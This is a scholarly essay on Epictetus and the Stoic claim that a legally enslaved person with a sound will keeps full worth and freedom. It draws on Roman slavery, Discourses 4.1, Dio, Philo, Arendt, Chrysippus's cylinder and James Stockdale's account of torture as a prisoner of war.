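# The Stoic claim that enslaved people keep their full worth, and whether such worth survives rule by a superior mind

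## Epictetus, Roman slavery and the basics of Stoic ethics

Stoicism is a school of philosophy that began in Athens around 300 BCE and later won many followers among educated Romans. Epictetus, one of its most influential teachers, had been a slave. He held that a person is, strictly speaking, a will, or capacity to judge and choose (*prohairesis* in Greek), and that a person's worth lies there. In his view, no owner can take that capacity, so slavery leaves what matters most intact, whatever it does to the body.

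The Stoics came from very different levels of ancient society. Zeno of Citium, the founder, was an immigrant from Cyprus and by tradition a merchant. Chrysippus, an immigrant from what is now southern Turkey, headed the school later in the third century BCE and organized its teaching into a system. Only fragments of his many writings survive, according to the World History Encyclopedia. Seneca was a Roman senator and adviser to the emperor Nero. The slaves he mentions having around him include a cook, a baker, masseurs and a personal trainer, according to the historian Keith Bradley's *The Bitter Chain of Slavery*. Marcus Aurelius ruled the empire from 161 to 180. He greatly admired Epictetus, according to *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, and one of his teachers, Junius Rusticus, had been Epictetus's disciple.

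### Epictetus's life and the texts

Epictetus was born in the 50s CE in Hierapolis, a Greek-speaking town in the south-west of modern Turkey. *Epictetus and the Imperial Court* (Millar, 1965) reports that an inscription describes him as a slave from birth. Nobody knows how he came to Rome. His owner there was Epaphroditus, a former slave who drafted Nero's replies to petitions, so the young Epictetus lived close to the top of the Roman state. According to the article *Epaphroditus* on the history site Livius, Epaphroditus exposed a plot against Nero in 65, grew rich, and helped the emperor kill himself three years later.

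While still enslaved, Epictetus studied under Musonius Rufus, a Roman Stoic. Wealthy households often educated intelligent slaves to serve as teachers, as Albert Watanabe explains in the Dickinson College Commentaries. Epaphroditus eventually freed Epictetus, at an unrecorded date, and Epictetus taught in Rome until the emperor Domitian banished philosophers from Italy in 89. He then opened a school at Nicopolis, on the west coast of Greece, and stayed there until he died around 135. He never married, though late in life he adopted a child whose parents could not support it.

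Epictetus was lame, and in the most famous story about him, his master caused this by twisting his leg. Epictetus remarked, smiling, that it would break, and when it did, he asked whether he had not said so. The story survives because the Christian theologian Origen quoted it in *Against Celsus*. Origen died in 253 or 254, well over a century after Epictetus. He took the story from Celsus, a pagan critic of Christianity, who used it to challenge Christians to name anything Jesus said under suffering that could equal it. The Suda, a Byzantine encyclopedia, instead attributes the lameness to rheumatism, and according to an old reference entry titled *Epictetus*, the commentator Simplicius thought he was born lame. Watanabe sees little evidence that Epaphroditus was so cruel. The anecdote is therefore poor evidence about Epictetus's life, though it is somewhat better evidence of what later admirers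 wanted from him.

Epictetus left no writings that we can confidently identify as his. The main text is the *Discourses*, of which four books survive out of at least eight. His student Arrian, a young man of high rank who later became a consul and historian, presented them as notes of Epictetus's talk. There is also a much shorter abridgement, the *Handbook*, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus* warns that the *Handbook* is in places misleading about his reasons.

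Scholars have long disputed how closely the *Discourses* follow Epictetus's actual words. In his covering letter, Arrian claims that he wrote down what he heard "word for word", as best he could. Theo Wirth argued in 1967 that Arrian had composed an idealised portrait, much as Xenophon did for Socrates, while Robert Dobbin argued in 1998 that Epictetus wrote the work himself. *Listening to the Philosophers* defends the traditional view that the *Discourses* are class notes. Epictetus read texts slowly with his students and stopped to question them, so a practised writer using abbreviations had time to keep up. The language also counts against Wirth's view, because the *Discourses* are in rough, everyday Greek, and Arrian would presumably have written a literary composition in the polished Attic of his histories. If either Dobbin or the traditional view is right, the thought belongs to Epictetus,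 which is what matters for philosophical purposes.

Epictetus addressed most of his surviving teaching about slavery to people who stood to own slaves. His students were mostly between fifteen and twenty-five and came from prominent families. He mocked them for quarrelling with the slaves at home before coming to pose as philosophers.

### Slavery in the Roman Empire

Nobody has a reliable count of the enslaved. Emily Wilson, in *I have gorgeous hair* (London Review of Books), puts them at 10 to 20 per cent of the empire's population in the first century CE. For Italy, the legal historian Egbert Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, cites an estimate of 13 to 28 per cent, which assumes a low total population.

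Roman law treated enslaved people as property. Owners could sell, lend or bequeath them much as they did livestock, and traditionally held the power of life and death over them. After Epictetus's death, Antoninus Pius, who became emperor in 138, forbade unrestrained violence against enslaved people without a legally recognised reason.

Beating slaves was ordinary in Rome. Bradley's examples from Martial's poems and Petronius's comic novel, the *Satyricon*, include a woman who hits her hairdresser with a mirror over one badly pinned ringlet, a man who flogs his cook for a poor dinner, and a rich host who keeps torturers on his staff and posts a notice that any slave who leaves the house without permission will get a hundred lashes. None of these is a report of fact, but Bradley argues that the jokes only work if readers found such conduct normal, and that writers in very different genres take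 the same things for granted. The physician Galen describes seeing a travelling companion slash two attendants on the head with a large knife because a piece of luggage had gone missing.

Martial likewise assumes that owners, both men and women, may use their slaves for sex. A freedman in the *Satyricon* boasts of having bought his partner's freedom so that nobody could wipe his hands in her hair. Enslaved couples also lived with the threat of being sold apart. Dealers improved their slaves' appearance for sale, and Galen knew of one who would plaster a slave's face with bean flour to hide the freckles.

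Slaves did, however, have a real chance of being freed. Many owners allowed a slave a *peculium*, a fund of money or goods that the slave managed as if it were private property. It might be a few clothes or animals, or include land and even other slaves. The owner still legally owned it and could take it back at any time, although custom made that less likely. Koops describes how slaves saved to buy their manumission, the formal grant of freedom. The state then charged 5 per cent of the slave's market value, a tax that Epictetus himself mentions.

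In a surviving will from 142, a cavalryman named Antonius Silvanus promised freedom to his slave Cronion if Cronion had handled everything properly and passed it on to the heir, with the estate to pay the tax. Koops reads this less as kindness than as a way to settle the accounts, since the heir needed an honest bookkeeper and the prospect of freedom gave Cronion a reason to be honest. Some bargains for freedom were enforceable. In the 160s Marcus Aurelius and his co-emperor ruled that a slave who had arranged for someone to buy him with the slave's own savings could go to court if the buyer then refused to free him. A simple promise from an owner gave the slave no such remedy, and no slave could force an owner to make a bargain.

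A freed slave could become a Roman citizen. The jurist Gaius writes in *The Four Commentaries of Gaius* that the slave had to be over thirty, the owner had to have full rights of ownership, and the release had to take a proper legal form. Greeks found this generous, and some modern historians concluded from it that Roman slavery was mild. Bradley thinks they judged the whole system by its successes. The evidence is heavily weighted towards people who did well, since freed slaves put up a great many of the tombstones. We know almost nothing about whether owners ever freed the slaves who worked their farms. In Roman Egypt, owners did not usually free women who could still bear children. Epictetus, an educated slave in a courtier's house, belonged to the group with the best prospects, and he says little about the chances of slaves outside it.

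### Impressions, assent and the good

Stoic ethics begins with what happens in the mind before a person acts. The Stoics say that a person has an impression when something seems true to them. Animals have impressions too and simply respond to them. Human beings can stop and ask whether an impression is true, then accept or reject it. The Stoics call this acceptance assent, and action follows from it. In the Greek myth, Medea kills her children because she has accepted that it is to her advantage. Epictetus thinks she would not have done it if someone had clearly shown her that she was deceived. He explains emotions in the same way. To be afraid, for example, is to have accepted that something bad is coming.

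Suppose a slave sees the owner reach for a whip. The impression contains the thought that blows are coming and the thought that this is a terrible thing to happen to a person. A Stoic would accept the first and reject the second. Flinching would not be a failure, since Epictetus grants that even the wisest person may turn pale or tremble at a sudden danger, so long as no false judgment follows.

Rejecting the second thought seems perverse unless one already accepts the Stoic theory of value. Epictetus derives that theory from an idea he believes everyone shares: the good is whatever benefits us and deserves pursuit without conditions. Health, money and high office don't meet that standard, because a person can use any of them well or badly. Only the good use itself meets it, which is a settled condition of the will in which one judges truly and chooses rightly. The Stoics call this condition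 virtue, and conclude that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. Epictetus groups everything outside the will together as "externals", including the body, property, reputation, other people and one's legal status as slave or free. The Stoics call these "indifferent", meaning neither good nor bad.

The weak point is the move from "people can misuse it" to "it is not good". Aristotle's followers agreed that money can ruin a fool, yet they still counted money and health as goods, lesser than virtue but necessary for a fully happy life. A Stoic must answer that virtue alone is enough for happiness. If that answer fails, an enslaved person may keep a sound will and still lack part of a good life.

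The Stoics still thought it reasonable to care about some indifferent things, such as health, because these suit human nature better than others do. They called such things "preferred". Epictetus compared this to a ball game, in which the players know the ball is worth nothing but chase it with all their strength because playing well is worth something. These preferences have limits. Chrysippus observed that a foot on its own would rather be clean, but that if it had a mind and understood that it belonged to a body, it would welcome stepping in the mud when the body needed it to. Epictetus applied this idea to human beings, whom he regarded as parts of a universe that Zeus governs well.

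The Stoics also divided people into the wise, who have complete virtue, and everyone else. No one is partly wise, just as a swimmer an arm's length below the surface is drowning as surely as one on the sea bed. The wise are extremely rare, and it was uncertain whether there had ever been one. The writer Donald Robertson notes that in one technical Stoic sense this makes most people slaves, whatever their legal position. People can still make progress, and Epictetus spent his career trying to help them do so. He had no patience with students who measured their progress by how much Chrysippus they had read. To him, progress meant turning away from externals and training the will.

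Epictetus thought the will was a safe place to direct one's effort because nothing external can compel it. In the *Discourses*, he imagines a tyrant threatening chains and gives the reply, "You may fetter my leg, but my will not even Zeus himself can overpower."

### Worth and rank

The Stoic claim concerns "dignity" in the sense usually meant in modern talk of human rights, a worth that all human beings have equally and cannot lose. The English word can also mean rank, which was more often the sense of the Latin *dignitas*, the standing a Roman had from birth, office or achievement. A consul had a great deal of it and a slave had none. No Stoic denied that slavery destroyed a person's rank, but they held that rank made no one better or worse as a human being.

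Epictetus's own example comes from the other end of the social scale. The emperor Vespasian ordered Helvidius Priscus, a Stoic senator, to stay away from the senate. Helvidius replied that the emperor could remove him, but that he had to attend as long as he was a member. Vespasian told him to attend and keep quiet. Helvidius said that if asked for his opinion, he must say what he thought right. When Vespasian threatened him with death, he answered that it was the emperor's part to kill and his own to die without fear. Vespasian eventually had him killed. In Epictetus's view, Helvidius lost his seat and his life, both of them externals, but was no worse a man.

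## Three meanings of slavery and the claim that only the wise are free

The early Stoics used the word "slavery" for three conditions. Diogenes Laertius lists them in a summary of Stoic ethics that draws largely on Zeno and Chrysippus. The summary is part of *Vitae philosophorum*, a Greek collection of philosophers' lives and doctrines that probably dates from the third century CE.

The Stoics distinguished three meanings of slavery. They defined freedom as "power of independent action", in R. D. Hicks's 1925 translation of Diogenes Laertius, and the meaning that interested them most was the lack of this power. They thought only the wise had it. Everyone else, in their view, was morally a slave, because they depended on external things that others could give or take away, and so acted on other people's terms. The second meaning is subordination, or being under another's power, whether or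 not that power is harsh. The third is legal slavery, which combines subordination with ownership. Diogenes Laertius adds that lordship over such a slave is also bad.

These conditions can occur separately. An emperor who lies awake worrying about plots is morally a slave, though he answers to nobody. A free-born courtier is subordinate to that emperor but not owned by him. If pirates captured a wise person and sold him, he would be a slave in law and under his buyer's power, but he could still act independently in the Stoic sense.

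Scholars disagree about what subordination covers. Robertson, in *Did Stoicism Condemn Slavery?*, takes it to mean forcible subjugation, such as capture by pirates or an enemy army, and takes ownership to cover people whom a master has bought. Andrew Erskine reads it more broadly. According to a 2012 review of *The Hellenistic Stoa*, his study of Stoic politics, he thinks that Zeno and Chrysippus saw society as a hierarchy of slavery, and that the subordination they rejected included one state's rule over another. The wording supports Erskine's reading. Diogenes Laertius describes legal slavery as possession plus subordination, so subordination has to be a lasting condition of every owned person. Capture is a single event that a slave born in the master's house never went through, so Robertson has to trace that slave's condition back to the capture of an ancestor.

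Diogenes Laertius does not rank the three meanings of slavery, but the Stoic theory of value implies a ranking. For the Stoics, moral slavery is a bad condition of the will, while having an owner is an external circumstance and so neither good nor bad. A Stoic would therefore rather be wise and legally enslaved than be a foolish emperor. Epictetus defends this preference in *Discourses* 4.1, the longest of his surviving talks.

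### The argument of *Discourses* 4.1

The talk wanders and doubles back, but its main argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A free person lives as he wishes. Nobody can compel or obstruct him, he gets what he desires, and he never runs into what he is trying to avoid.
2. Nobody wishes to live in error, or in fear, grief or envy.
3. So people who live in error or fear do not live as they wish, and they are not free, whatever their legal status.
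4. Whoever has power over what I desire or fear is my master.
5. Other people and chance have power over every external, including my body, my property and the lives of my children.
6. So anyone who sets their heart on externals has masters.
7. Nobody else has power over what I accept as true or what I choose to want.
8. So a person who wants only what lies within the will has no master, and lives as he wishes.

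The first three steps rely on a Socratic view of wishing. A man who drinks heavily and enjoys it does not wish to be in error, but he does wish to drink, and nobody is stopping him. In the ordinary sense he lives as he wishes. Epictetus has to claim, and many people will not accept, that the man really wishes for a good life and fails to get it because he is wrong about what a good life contains.

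The claim about masters rests instead on an observation about how threats work. Epictetus says that nobody fears Caesar himself. People fear death, banishment, prison, disgrace and the loss of their property, all of which Caesar can inflict. They don't love Caesar either, unless he has great merit. They love money and the offices he hands out. If someone did not mind exile, Caesar could not control him by threatening it.

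This is good psychology, but it defines a master very broadly. A pharmacist controls the insulin a diabetic needs to stay alive, but we would not normally call her the diabetic's master, because she cannot withhold it on a whim or demand obedience in return. Epictetus even counts circumstances as masters, although circumstances such as a fever cannot give orders. He is describing exposure to loss. Legal slavery involves that too, but also a person who gives commands and can enforce them.

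The classicist A. A. Long connects the argument to Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by other people, and positive liberty, which is being your own master. In Literary Hub's *What the Stoic Philosophers Knew About Being Free*, Long argues that for Epictetus each entails the other. If I limit my wishes to things I fully control, nobody can interfere with my getting them, and I am thereby in charge of my life. The two are equivalent only because I have limited my wishes in this way. Prisoners who stop wanting to leave are still locked in, even though the locked door no longer frustrates their wishes.

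### The consul, the soldier and the friend of Caesar

Epictetus applies the argument to people near the top of Roman society, beginning with a senator who has been consul twice. He warns that anyone who tells this man he is as much a slave as someone sold three times can expect a beating. The senator protests that his parents were free, that nobody can buy him, that he is Caesar's friend and that he owns many slaves. When Epictetus asks about compulsion, the senator replies that only Caesar, the lord of all, can compel him. Epictetus answers that the senator has admitted to having one master, that he should take no comfort from sharing him with everyone else, and that he is a slave in a large household.

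That argument is hasty and a little unfair, because the senator has admitted only to subordination. To prove moral slavery, Epictetus needs to show that the senator wants or fears something that another person controls. He therefore turns from Caesar to love, asking whether the senator has ever been in love, and whether he ever flattered his own slave girl and kissed her feet. The same man would be outraged if anyone made him kiss Caesar's feet.

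A more extreme case is Thrasonides, a soldier in Menander's comedy *The Hated Man*. He goes out at night, when his slave Geta would go only if ordered, and Geta would complain all the way of his bitter slavery. Thrasonides says a worthless girl has enslaved him, though no enemy ever could. He calls for a sword and is furious when someone refuses, out of kindness, to give him one. He sends presents to the woman who hates him, begs and weeps, and cheers up at the smallest success.

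Epictetus does not discuss this woman's own position. Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoics admired Thrasonides because he had her in his power and kept away from her, knowing that she hated him. The "master" in the example is therefore a woman whom the soldier could have forced. Philo, a Jewish philosopher who lived in Alexandria a generation or two before Epictetus and borrowed heavily from the Stoics, makes a similar point in *Every Good Man Is Free*. He says he has often seen beautiful young slaves gain complete mastery over doting owners, who plead for a kind look and dance for joy if they get one.

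This may be an accurate account of the owner's state of mind, but it is badly misleading about the relationship. An infatuated owner can lose interest, sell the slave or resort to force. The owner may depend emotionally on the slave, but the slave is still in the owner's power, and a writer who calls both conditions slavery can easily overlook the slave's position.

The friend of Caesar is a better example, because he is a slave in two senses at once. Epictetus calls him as a witness and asks whether he slept more soundly before he became the emperor's friend or since. The man begs him to stop. He hardly sleeps, because someone is always coming to tell him that Caesar is awake. If he isn't invited to dinner he is hurt, and if he is invited he eats like a slave at his master's table, terrified of saying something stupid. Epictetus adds that a man of his importance fears being beheaded rather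 than whipped. He is subordinate to the emperor, and he stays at the table because he wants what the emperor can give.

Epictetus's test for such people is whether they say "Master" sincerely and with feeling. A man who does is a slave, he says, even if twelve attendants walk in front of him carrying the rods that mark a consul. He distinguishes small slaves, who flatter someone for a dinner, from great slaves, who do it for a province or a consulship. The philosopher Richard Taylor wrote in *Willing Slaves* that the passage about saying "Master" had burned itself into his memory decades earlier and shaped a considerable part of his life.

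A person who passes the test may still not be free. Epictetus compares him to a slave at the Saturnalia, the December festival when Roman slaves could speak and amuse themselves freely. The slave's master is away but will soon be back. Someone may feel independent for years because nobody has yet threatened anything he cares about. Moral slavery depends on a person's attachments, so it can exist without visible distress.

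### The freed slave

Epictetus then turns to the other end of society, to a slave who longs for his owner to free him. The slave is sure that freedom will make him happy at once, and that he will speak to everyone as an equal and come and go as he likes. Once freed, he immediately has nowhere to eat, so he looks for someone to flatter in return for dinner. He may have to sell his body and endure dreadful things. If he does find someone to feed him, he has fallen into a slavery much worse than the old one. Or perhaps he gets rich, falls for a girl who makes him miserable, and starts to miss his former life, when somebody else clothed him, fed him and nursed him through illness in exchange for only a few services.

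The man next decides that he will be happy once he has the gold ring of the equestrian order, the rank below senator. When he gets it, he decides he needs a military career, and on campaign he suffers like a slave under the whip. Finally he enters the senate, which Epictetus calls the finest and most splendid slavery of all.

The story shows that legal freedom is not enough for freedom in Epictetus's sense. A change of status does not alter what someone wants, and a freedman who needs a patron's dinner has traded one master for several. The story does not show that the man was better off as a slave. Epictetus cannot use the man's nostalgia as evidence for that, since on his own theory the man is wrong to think that food and shoes make a life good. The story also leaves out why the freedman might be destitute. If he had spent his savings on buying his release, slavery could have caused some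 of his later hardship.

An owner could easily misuse the passage by telling his slaves that freedom would only make them hungry and that he does them a favour by feeding and nursing them. He could also tell himself that freeing anyone is not urgent. The second half of the story makes this use awkward, because a rich owner is at a later stage of the same story. If the freedman's disappointments were a reason to leave slaves in slavery, the senator's would be a reason to keep people out of the senate. Epictetus recommends neither, and his remedy for both men is to learn what is good and what is not. Still, he gives his well-born students no reason here to think that freeing anyone matters.

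### Cicero, Dio and Philo on the same claim

Most of this argument predates Epictetus. Cicero, who was not a Stoic, wrote up several of the school's most surprising doctrines as rhetorical exercises in 46 BCE. The fifth says that only the wise person is free and that every fool is a slave. Cicero starts with a general who cannot control his own passions, and asks how he could command anyone free. He then defines liberty as the power to live as you please, and argues that only someone who follows what is right lives that way. Epictetus opens *Discourses* 4.1 with the same steps more than a century later. The Stand-Up Philosophers' *Stoic Paradoxes*, a modern commentary on Cicero's work, warns readers that slavery has a special meaning here.

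In *The Fourteenth Discourse*, Dio Chrysostom, a Greek orator of about Epictetus's age, rejects several ordinary definitions of freedom and slavery. He argues that free people can obey others, as singers obey the leader of their chorus, soldiers their general and patients their doctor. Even King Darius of Persia let Egyptian surgeons pull and twist his foot when he dislocated his ankle. Having been paid for does not make someone a slave either, since families pay ransoms for free relatives, and a slave who buys himself does not become his own slave. Nor does being in the power of someone who can imprison or kill you, since pirates have that power over their captives and judges over defendants.

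Dio concludes that freedom is knowledge of what is allowed and what is forbidden, and that slavery is ignorance of it. This conclusion depends on a special sense of "allowed". Dio argues that wrongdoing always damages the wrongdoer, so nobody is really allowed to do it, and only the wise know what they may do. The Great King of Persia could therefore be a slave despite his tall crown, and a man in heavy fetters who has been sold many times could be freer than the king.

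Each counterexample from Dio's speaker shows that one feature of slavery, taken alone, does not make a person a slave, but none addresses the features in combination. A sick king obeys his surgeon for a morning, for his own good, and can dismiss him afterwards, whereas a slave obeys an owner for life, mostly for the owner's benefit, and the owner can sell him. The speaker considers the objection that masters give orders for their own profit. He replies that a wise master wants his slaves alive, healthy and honest, which benefits the slaves too. This reply is convenient for owners, but a farmer could say the same about his oxen, and it fails wherever an owner can make more money by working people to death and replacing them.

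Philo uses some of the same cases. Soldiers on campaign carry loads like pack animals and dig ditches, but nobody counts them as slaves, and children obey their parents. He adds that if buying someone made you his master, then the buyer of a lion would be its master, yet a threatening look from the lion would be enough to show the buyer that he is not. But Philo is more careful than Dio about what he is trying to prove. At the start he separates slavery of the body, in which other people are the masters, from slavery of the soul, in which vices and passions are. He sets aside slavery of the body because bad luck can bring it on the best of people, and says that his subject is slavery of the soul.

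### Has the word changed its meaning?

Philo's distinction between two kinds of slavery invites an objection. "A good person is free" and "this good person is a slave" can both be true if "free" and "slave" concern different kinds of slavery, so nothing about legal slavery follows from the Stoic claim. Anyone who infers from "a wise slave is free" that a wise slave has lost nothing that people ordinarily mean by freedom is equivocating, because the meaning of "free" has changed partway through the argument.

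Dio answers this in a companion speech, the *Fifteenth Discourse*, in which two men are arguing and the one who is losing sneers that the other is not even free. His opponent asks how anyone could know, since a person's parentage rests on the mother's word and Athenian men sleep with their maidservants. People also apply the test of sale inconsistently. An Athenian in the dialogue would never agree that a fellow citizen became a slave when an enemy captured and sold him, but he will not admit that a Thracian prince on sale in Athens is free. Dio's speaker concludes that "noble" and "free" properly describe virtue, in people as in animals. We call a horse noble when it is spirited and built for racing, without asking who its sire was. On this view, philosophers use the words correctly and ordinary people have distorted them.

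The history of language in that reply is guesswork, and horse breeders do ask about the sire. The historian Kostas Vlassopoulos offers much better support in *Greek Slavery* (2011), which studies how Greeks used *doulos*, their main word for a slave. Modern historians usually define slavery as a form of property. Vlassopoulos argues that this was Aristotle's definition and a minority view, and that most Greeks used *doulos* for anyone under another's power, including a lover, a city under foreign rule and a person in the grip of money. For people as property they had another word, *andrapodon*. Thucydides uses the verb related to *andrapodon* for the people of Eion and Scyros, whom the Athenians sold, and the verb related to *doulos* for Naxos, which the Athenians forced back under their control. Vlassopoulos concludes that the wider uses of *doulos* were not metaphors.

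If he is right, the Stoics kept an existing meaning of the word, being under the power of something else, and argued about what really has power over a person. They were therefore not changing the subject. But this gives less support to the claim that a wise slave is free, because a slave whose owner can whip and sell him is plainly under another's power, however calm he is about it. On the ordinary Greek meaning he is still a *doulos*. The early Stoics seem to have recognised this, since they listed subordination and ownership separately instead of treating them as forms of moral slavery.

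The objection still allows the more modest conclusion that legal freedom is no guarantee against living at someone else's command. People dread slavery largely because it means living that way, and Epictetus shows that a senator can live that way too. It does not follow that legal slavery, or the loss of legal freedom, is harmless.

Long thinks the redefinition also had social force, though he grants that Zeno's claim can look elitist and insensitive to people who were literally enslaved. The Greek economy depended on slaves, and Greeks habitually judged people by whether they were slave or free. Zeno told them that this was the wrong measure and that liberty came from philosophy, not manumission. This challenged conventional rank, but mainly by lowering the consul's standing. Calling a consul a slave is insulting only if the audience already despises slaves, and Epictetus relies on that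 contempt whenever he uses the word as a rebuke. A listener could come to think less of consuls without changing his opinion of his own slaves.

In "What Is Freedom?", an essay reprinted in *The Portable Hannah Arendt*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt calls inner freedom "derivative". For most of antiquity, she argues, freedom was a status that let a man leave home and speak and act among his equals. People who had no such place in the world later retreated into themselves and described what they found there in political language. Epictetus took the relation of a master to his household and applied it within a single person, who now ruled himself. Arendt concludes that nobody would know anything of inner freedom without first having experienced freedom as a tangible fact.

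The language of *Discourses* 4.1 supports Arendt's account. Epictetus speaks of a citadel within us and of the tyrants we must throw out of it. He also describes philosophical training as producing someone to assert our freedom, a term from the legal process for claiming that a person is not a slave. Long likewise links the inward turn in Greek ethics to the time when Athens had lost its independence to Macedonia. Arendt places the discovery in late antiquity, which is too late for Zeno, but the pattern she describes also fits his situation.

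A Stoic can reply that where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. Someone might learn what health is from the body and then find that the mind can be healthy or sick as well. That is a fair answer to Arendt's historical point, but her point about meaning is a stronger objection because of one step in Epictetus's argument. He asks whether freedom is a good thing, and his listener says that it is the greatest good. Epictetus then reasons that nobody who has the greatest good can be unhappy, so an unhappy king cannot be free. But the listener's answer came from what he already knew about freedom, in a society where people without it could be sold at auction. He was praising the life of a person without an owner. If that life is an indifferent, he should take his answer back, and Epictetus would need another way to persuade him that inner freedom is worth having.

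## Why the will cannot be compelled, and what captives report

The Stoics could call a legally enslaved person free only if an owner had no way to compel the will. Epictetus argues for this in several of his talks. In one, a powerful man orders him to reveal a secret, and Epictetus refuses because telling is in his own power. When the man threatens him with chains, prison and execution, Epictetus replies that not even Zeus can overpower his will, that these punishments would affect only his body, and that he never said nobody could cut off his head.

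In another talk, Epictetus jokes about fortune-telling. A man asks a diviner to read an animal's entrails, and the diviner finds that the man has a will nobody can hinder or compel. The diviner explains that nobody can stop him from accepting what is true or make him accept what is false. The man objects that a threat of death does compel him. In George Long's Victorian translation, the diviner answers that "will compelled will", meaning that the man was compelled by his own opinion that obeying is better than dying.

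*Discourses* 4.1 adds the case of physical force. If someone holds me back when I try to walk, he stops my body as he could stop a stone, but I can still decide to walk.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. I act only when I have accepted an impression, for instance that handing over my money is the thing to do.
2. Nobody can make me accept what seems to me false, or reject what seems to me true.
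3. Someone who threatens me changes what will happen if I refuse. He gets me to act only if I judge that the threatened harm is worse than doing what he wants.
4. That judgment is an assent, so it is my own act.
5. If I give in, then, my own will has moved me. If I refuse, he can do things only to my body and my other externals.
6. So nobody else can compel my will.

The second step is sound but incomplete. Suppose a gunman orders me to believe that seven is an even number. I can say that it is, and I may badly want to believe it, but I can't. He can't change my belief by ordering me to, and I can't change it at will either, because beliefs follow how things seem to us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Epictetus regarded our inability to accept what we clearly see to be false as the most basic fact about human beings. But this leaves a gap in the argument, because someone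 who could change how things seem to me could change my beliefs without giving me orders.

The conclusion also relies on a narrow sense of "compel". In everyday speech, a robber compels me to hand over my money if he leaves me no reasonable alternative. Epictetus means that nobody can produce my decision without going through my judgment. He thinks this follows from the idea of a capacity to decide, since a decision that somebody else forced would not be a decision. That makes the conclusion very secure, but it also means that everyone who gave in to a threat had an uncompelled will. Fools have this minimal freedom as much as the wise do, so it is much less than the freedom the Stoics reserved for the wise.

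Epictetus applies the point to everything people do. A magistrate tells him that when his little daughter was dangerously ill, he could not bear to stay with her and left the house until someone brought news that she had recovered. Epictetus insists that the man's own opinion about what was happening drove him away, not anything outside him. He says an opinion also made a racing fan hide his face while his favourite horse ran and then faint when it won. He concludes that the magistrate should stop blaming his slaves, neighbours, wife or children for what he himself does. This advice is useful for a magistrate but much harder to accept when it is given to slaves.

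### Chrysippus's cylinder

Even if my own judgment moves me, something must have caused that judgment. The Stoics could hardly deny this, because they believed that everything is governed by fate, an unbroken chain of causes that includes human decisions. Their opponents used this belief against them in an argument that D'Jeranian (2025) sets out in *Le compatibilisme chrysippéen*. If everything happens by fate, everything has an earlier cause, including our impulses to act and whatever follows from them, such as our assents. If the cause of an impulse lies outside us, neither the impulse nor its results are in our power. Nobody would then deserve praise or punishment for anything.

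Chrysippus answered with a comparison that survives in Cicero's *De Fato* and in Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany of the second century CE. Someone who pushes a stone cylinder down a slope starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. A cube would scrape along for a moment and stop. In the same way, an impression from outside starts a response, but what a person does with the impression depends on that person's mind. If an overseer raises his whip at two men and only one obeys, the threat was the same, so the difference must lie in the men. Chrysippus therefore held that each man's response is his own, even though it has causes that go back before his birth.

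Paulo Ferreira argues that Chrysippus was correcting what people mean when they call something "in our power". They had assumed that an act is in my power only if it ultimately begins with me, but Chrysippus required only that my own nature be enough to explain it. On Ferreira's reading, Chrysippus changed the idea of just punishment to match, making its purpose reform rather than retribution.

Ancient critics thought this was an evasion. Cicero says that Chrysippus's own wording leads him back to the necessity he wanted to escape. Plutarch's polemic *De Stoicorum repugnantiis* argues that either our assents, virtues and vices are not in our power, or fate is not as invincible as Chrysippus says.

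An enslaved person doesn't need to settle that dispute about fate. The more pressing problem is that the cylinder did not choose its shape, and a mason could recut it into a cube. Chrysippus shows how an act can have outside causes and still belong to the agent, but he doesn't show that other people are unable to change the agent's character. If they can, an owner may be able to change the will, which Epictetus says no owner can reach.

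### Threats

Epictetus's argument deals well with threats. His model is Paconius Agrippinus, whom the senate tried under Nero. When someone told Agrippinus that the trial was under way, he said he hoped it would go well, but it was time for his exercise and cold bath. When he later learned that the senate had condemned him, he asked whether to exile or death, and what would happen to his property. Told that it was exile and that he could keep his property, he said, "Let us go to Aricia then," and suggested having dinner there, at the first stop on the road out of Rome.

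Agrippinus was rich and had somewhere to go, but he is a real example of a man an emperor could not control by threatening exile.

Giving in to a threat is not always a mistake, even for a Stoic, since some externals are reasonable to prefer. An enslaved woman who obeys so that her owner will not sell her away from her child may be judging correctly. To say that her own will "compelled" her does not criticize her or excuse the owner. George Long points out in a note to Epictetus that Roman law refused to enforce agreements made under threat. In his view, this was because threats defeat the purpose of law, which is to let everyone act independently within it, and not because the victim lacked free will. So it is consistent to say both that she chose and that the owner wronged her.

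### Torture

The man who demands the secret threatens Epictetus with chains, prison and death, but does not torture him for it. Torture also involves a threat, since the victim can expect more pain, but the victim is already in pain while trying to think.

James Stockdale, an American naval pilot, believed he had tested Epictetus on this point. He first read the *Handbook* as a graduate student at Stanford in the early 1960s and kept Epictetus by his bed at sea. In September 1965 ground fire brought down his plane over North Vietnam. He spent eight years as a prisoner, four of them in solitary confinement, and his captors tortured him fifteen times. In *Courage under Fire*, a 1993 lecture in London, Stockdale concludes that Epictetus's doctrines passed "with flying colors".

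The details of Stockdale's account support the Stoic claim less than his verdict does. Interrogators usually bound a prisoner with very tight ropes and folded him forward, which cut off the circulation in his upper body and made him feel that he was suffocating. Stockdale says that within minutes a man would blurt out answers, "sometimes correct answers", to questions about anything the interrogators knew he knew. They also tape-recorded confessions. Every American went through this before he could make contact with another.

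Epictetus said that keeping the secret was in his power. When the prisoner in Hanoi talked, he may have judged that speaking was better than more pain. In that case his will compelled itself, and a competent torturer can bring nearly anyone to that judgment. Or the words may have come out without his assent, as a wise man might turn pale at a sudden danger. But answering correctly, unlike turning pale, requires the prisoner to understand the question and remember the fact. If people can do all that without assenting, then speech is sometimes as much an external as a leg is. In either case the secret is not safe, though the prisoner's beliefs about right and wrong may be unchanged.

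Stockdale takes the first view. He quotes Epictetus's reply about the fear of death, and says he knew of no prisoner who quieted his conscience with a theory about causes. After torturing a man with ropes, the guards left him alone for about a month. When another American first whispered to him, the new prisoner typically answered that he was a traitor and not worth talking to. Stockdale concluded that shame, not pain, brings a man down, and that his own broken leg, shoulder and back were trivial by comparison. This fits the Stoic view that the only real harm is harm to one's character, but the way the prisoners recovered fits it less well. The man on the other side of the wall would reply that everyone had made statements under torture and would ask the newcomer's name, which Stockdale says was the turning point for most of them. Their friend was telling them, in effect, that nobody could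 have held out, which is close to the excuse that Epictetus refuses to accept.

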